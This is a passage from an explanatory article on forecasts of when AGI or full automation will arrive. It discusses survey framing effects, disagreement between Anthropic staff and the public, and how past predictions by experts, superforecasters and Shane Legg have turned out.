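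The 2098 date may not describe many people's views. In the 2023 answers, Adamczewski found two large clusters of researchers, one that thought full automation by 2100 was almost certain and another that thought it had almost no chance. When opinion is split like that, a fairly small number of people changing sides can move the median by decades.

He treats the two questions as versions of the same one and combines the 2023 answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Of seven papers he found that cited the 2023 survey's dates, six gave the earlier date, for tasks, and left out the one for occupations.

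### Asking for a year or a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. It asked half the respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a given chance of being feasible, and the other half for the chance that it would be feasible within a given number of years. The form of the question affected the 2023 answers about high-level machine intelligence.

| What respondents had to give | Median answer |
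| --- | --- |
| The number of years until a 50% chance | 20 years (2043) |
| The chance within 20 years | 30% |
| The chance within 40 years | 50% (2063) |

For the same threshold, the 50% date was 20 years later among people asked for a probability than among people asked for a date. The published median of 2047 combines both kinds of answer. Adamczewski found this effect systematically across the survey's milestones, so a single median date makes researchers' opinions look more settled than they are.

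Survey forecasts also depend on the answers offered. In its first report on the panel, the Forecasting Research Institute had respondents choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* argues that even the slow scenario described very advanced AI, leaving no suitable option for respondents who expected less.

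### Disagreement about progress

Differing definitions can't fully explain why forecasts disagree, because people disagree even when they answer the same question. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US adults and Anthropic staff the same questions. They found that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Anthropic's staff see new models early, which should help them forecast, but they also work for a company that benefits from high expectations. The survey can't separate these influences.

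More than half of Anthropic staff thought that by 2030 AI could do 80% or more of the work they do now, but only 5% of US workers thought so about their own jobs. This gap is harder to interpret because Anthropic employs many programmers and most US workers do something else.

Sarma and colleagues write that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data can reach very different conclusions. They attribute much of this to disagreement over whether larger versions of today's models will be enough for AGI or a new approach is needed. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% of the researchers thought a fundamental breakthrough was necessary and 19.4% thought current methods were enough.

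Other forecasts appear to disagree because they predict different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first time a capability exists, its use in ordinary products, and its measurable effect on the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some forecasts have underestimated how soon AI would reach specific achievements. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of the gold-medal performance it achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The tournament had 172 questions, so a few unlikely events should have happened anyway, and one miss is only weak evidence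 of bias.

The panel may also have been too cautious in spring 2026, when it forecast the longest task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was less than half an hour below both medians, with more than seven months of the year left.

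Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier failed predictions. But the predictions that have already failed must have been too early, since a forecast of 2060 can't yet be marked wrong. This record therefore can't show whether forecasters in general expect human-level AI too soon.

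Forecast dates have mostly moved earlier. AI Impacts' median forecast for when AI will be able to do every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the 2024 survey, or from 45 years away to 18. Forecasters may be learning from faster progress than they expected, though Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

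Individual forecasters have revised their dates both earlier and later. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) follows the same people over time, because a group's median can change when different people answer. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, which is a reason not to extrapolate from the latest revision.

Legg's forecast has hardly changed. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Patel reads out a 2011 blog post in which Legg left his prediction for human-level AGI unchanged, as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode (the single likeliest year) of 2025. The distribution has a long tail of late dates, so its median lies between the two, at about 2027. Legg said he formed this view around 2001, when he came to expect decades of exponential growth in computing power and data. That expectation has held up well, but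 this doesn't yet confirm his date for AGI.

Sarma and colleagues rate predictions of specific years as having low reliability, mainly because no AGI forecast has reached its target date and the results depend heavily on uncertain assumptions. AI researchers usually have no track record as forecasters, superforecasters know less about AI, and nobody has evidence for how much weight to give each group. Skill at forecasting next year's test scores may not carry over to forecasting an unprecedented event.

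Legg's forecast will be one of the first in the table that anyone can check. He gave it a 50% chance, so a single outcome can't prove him right or wrong. To determine the outcome, people would first have to agree on how to run his months-long search for failures, and then run it.
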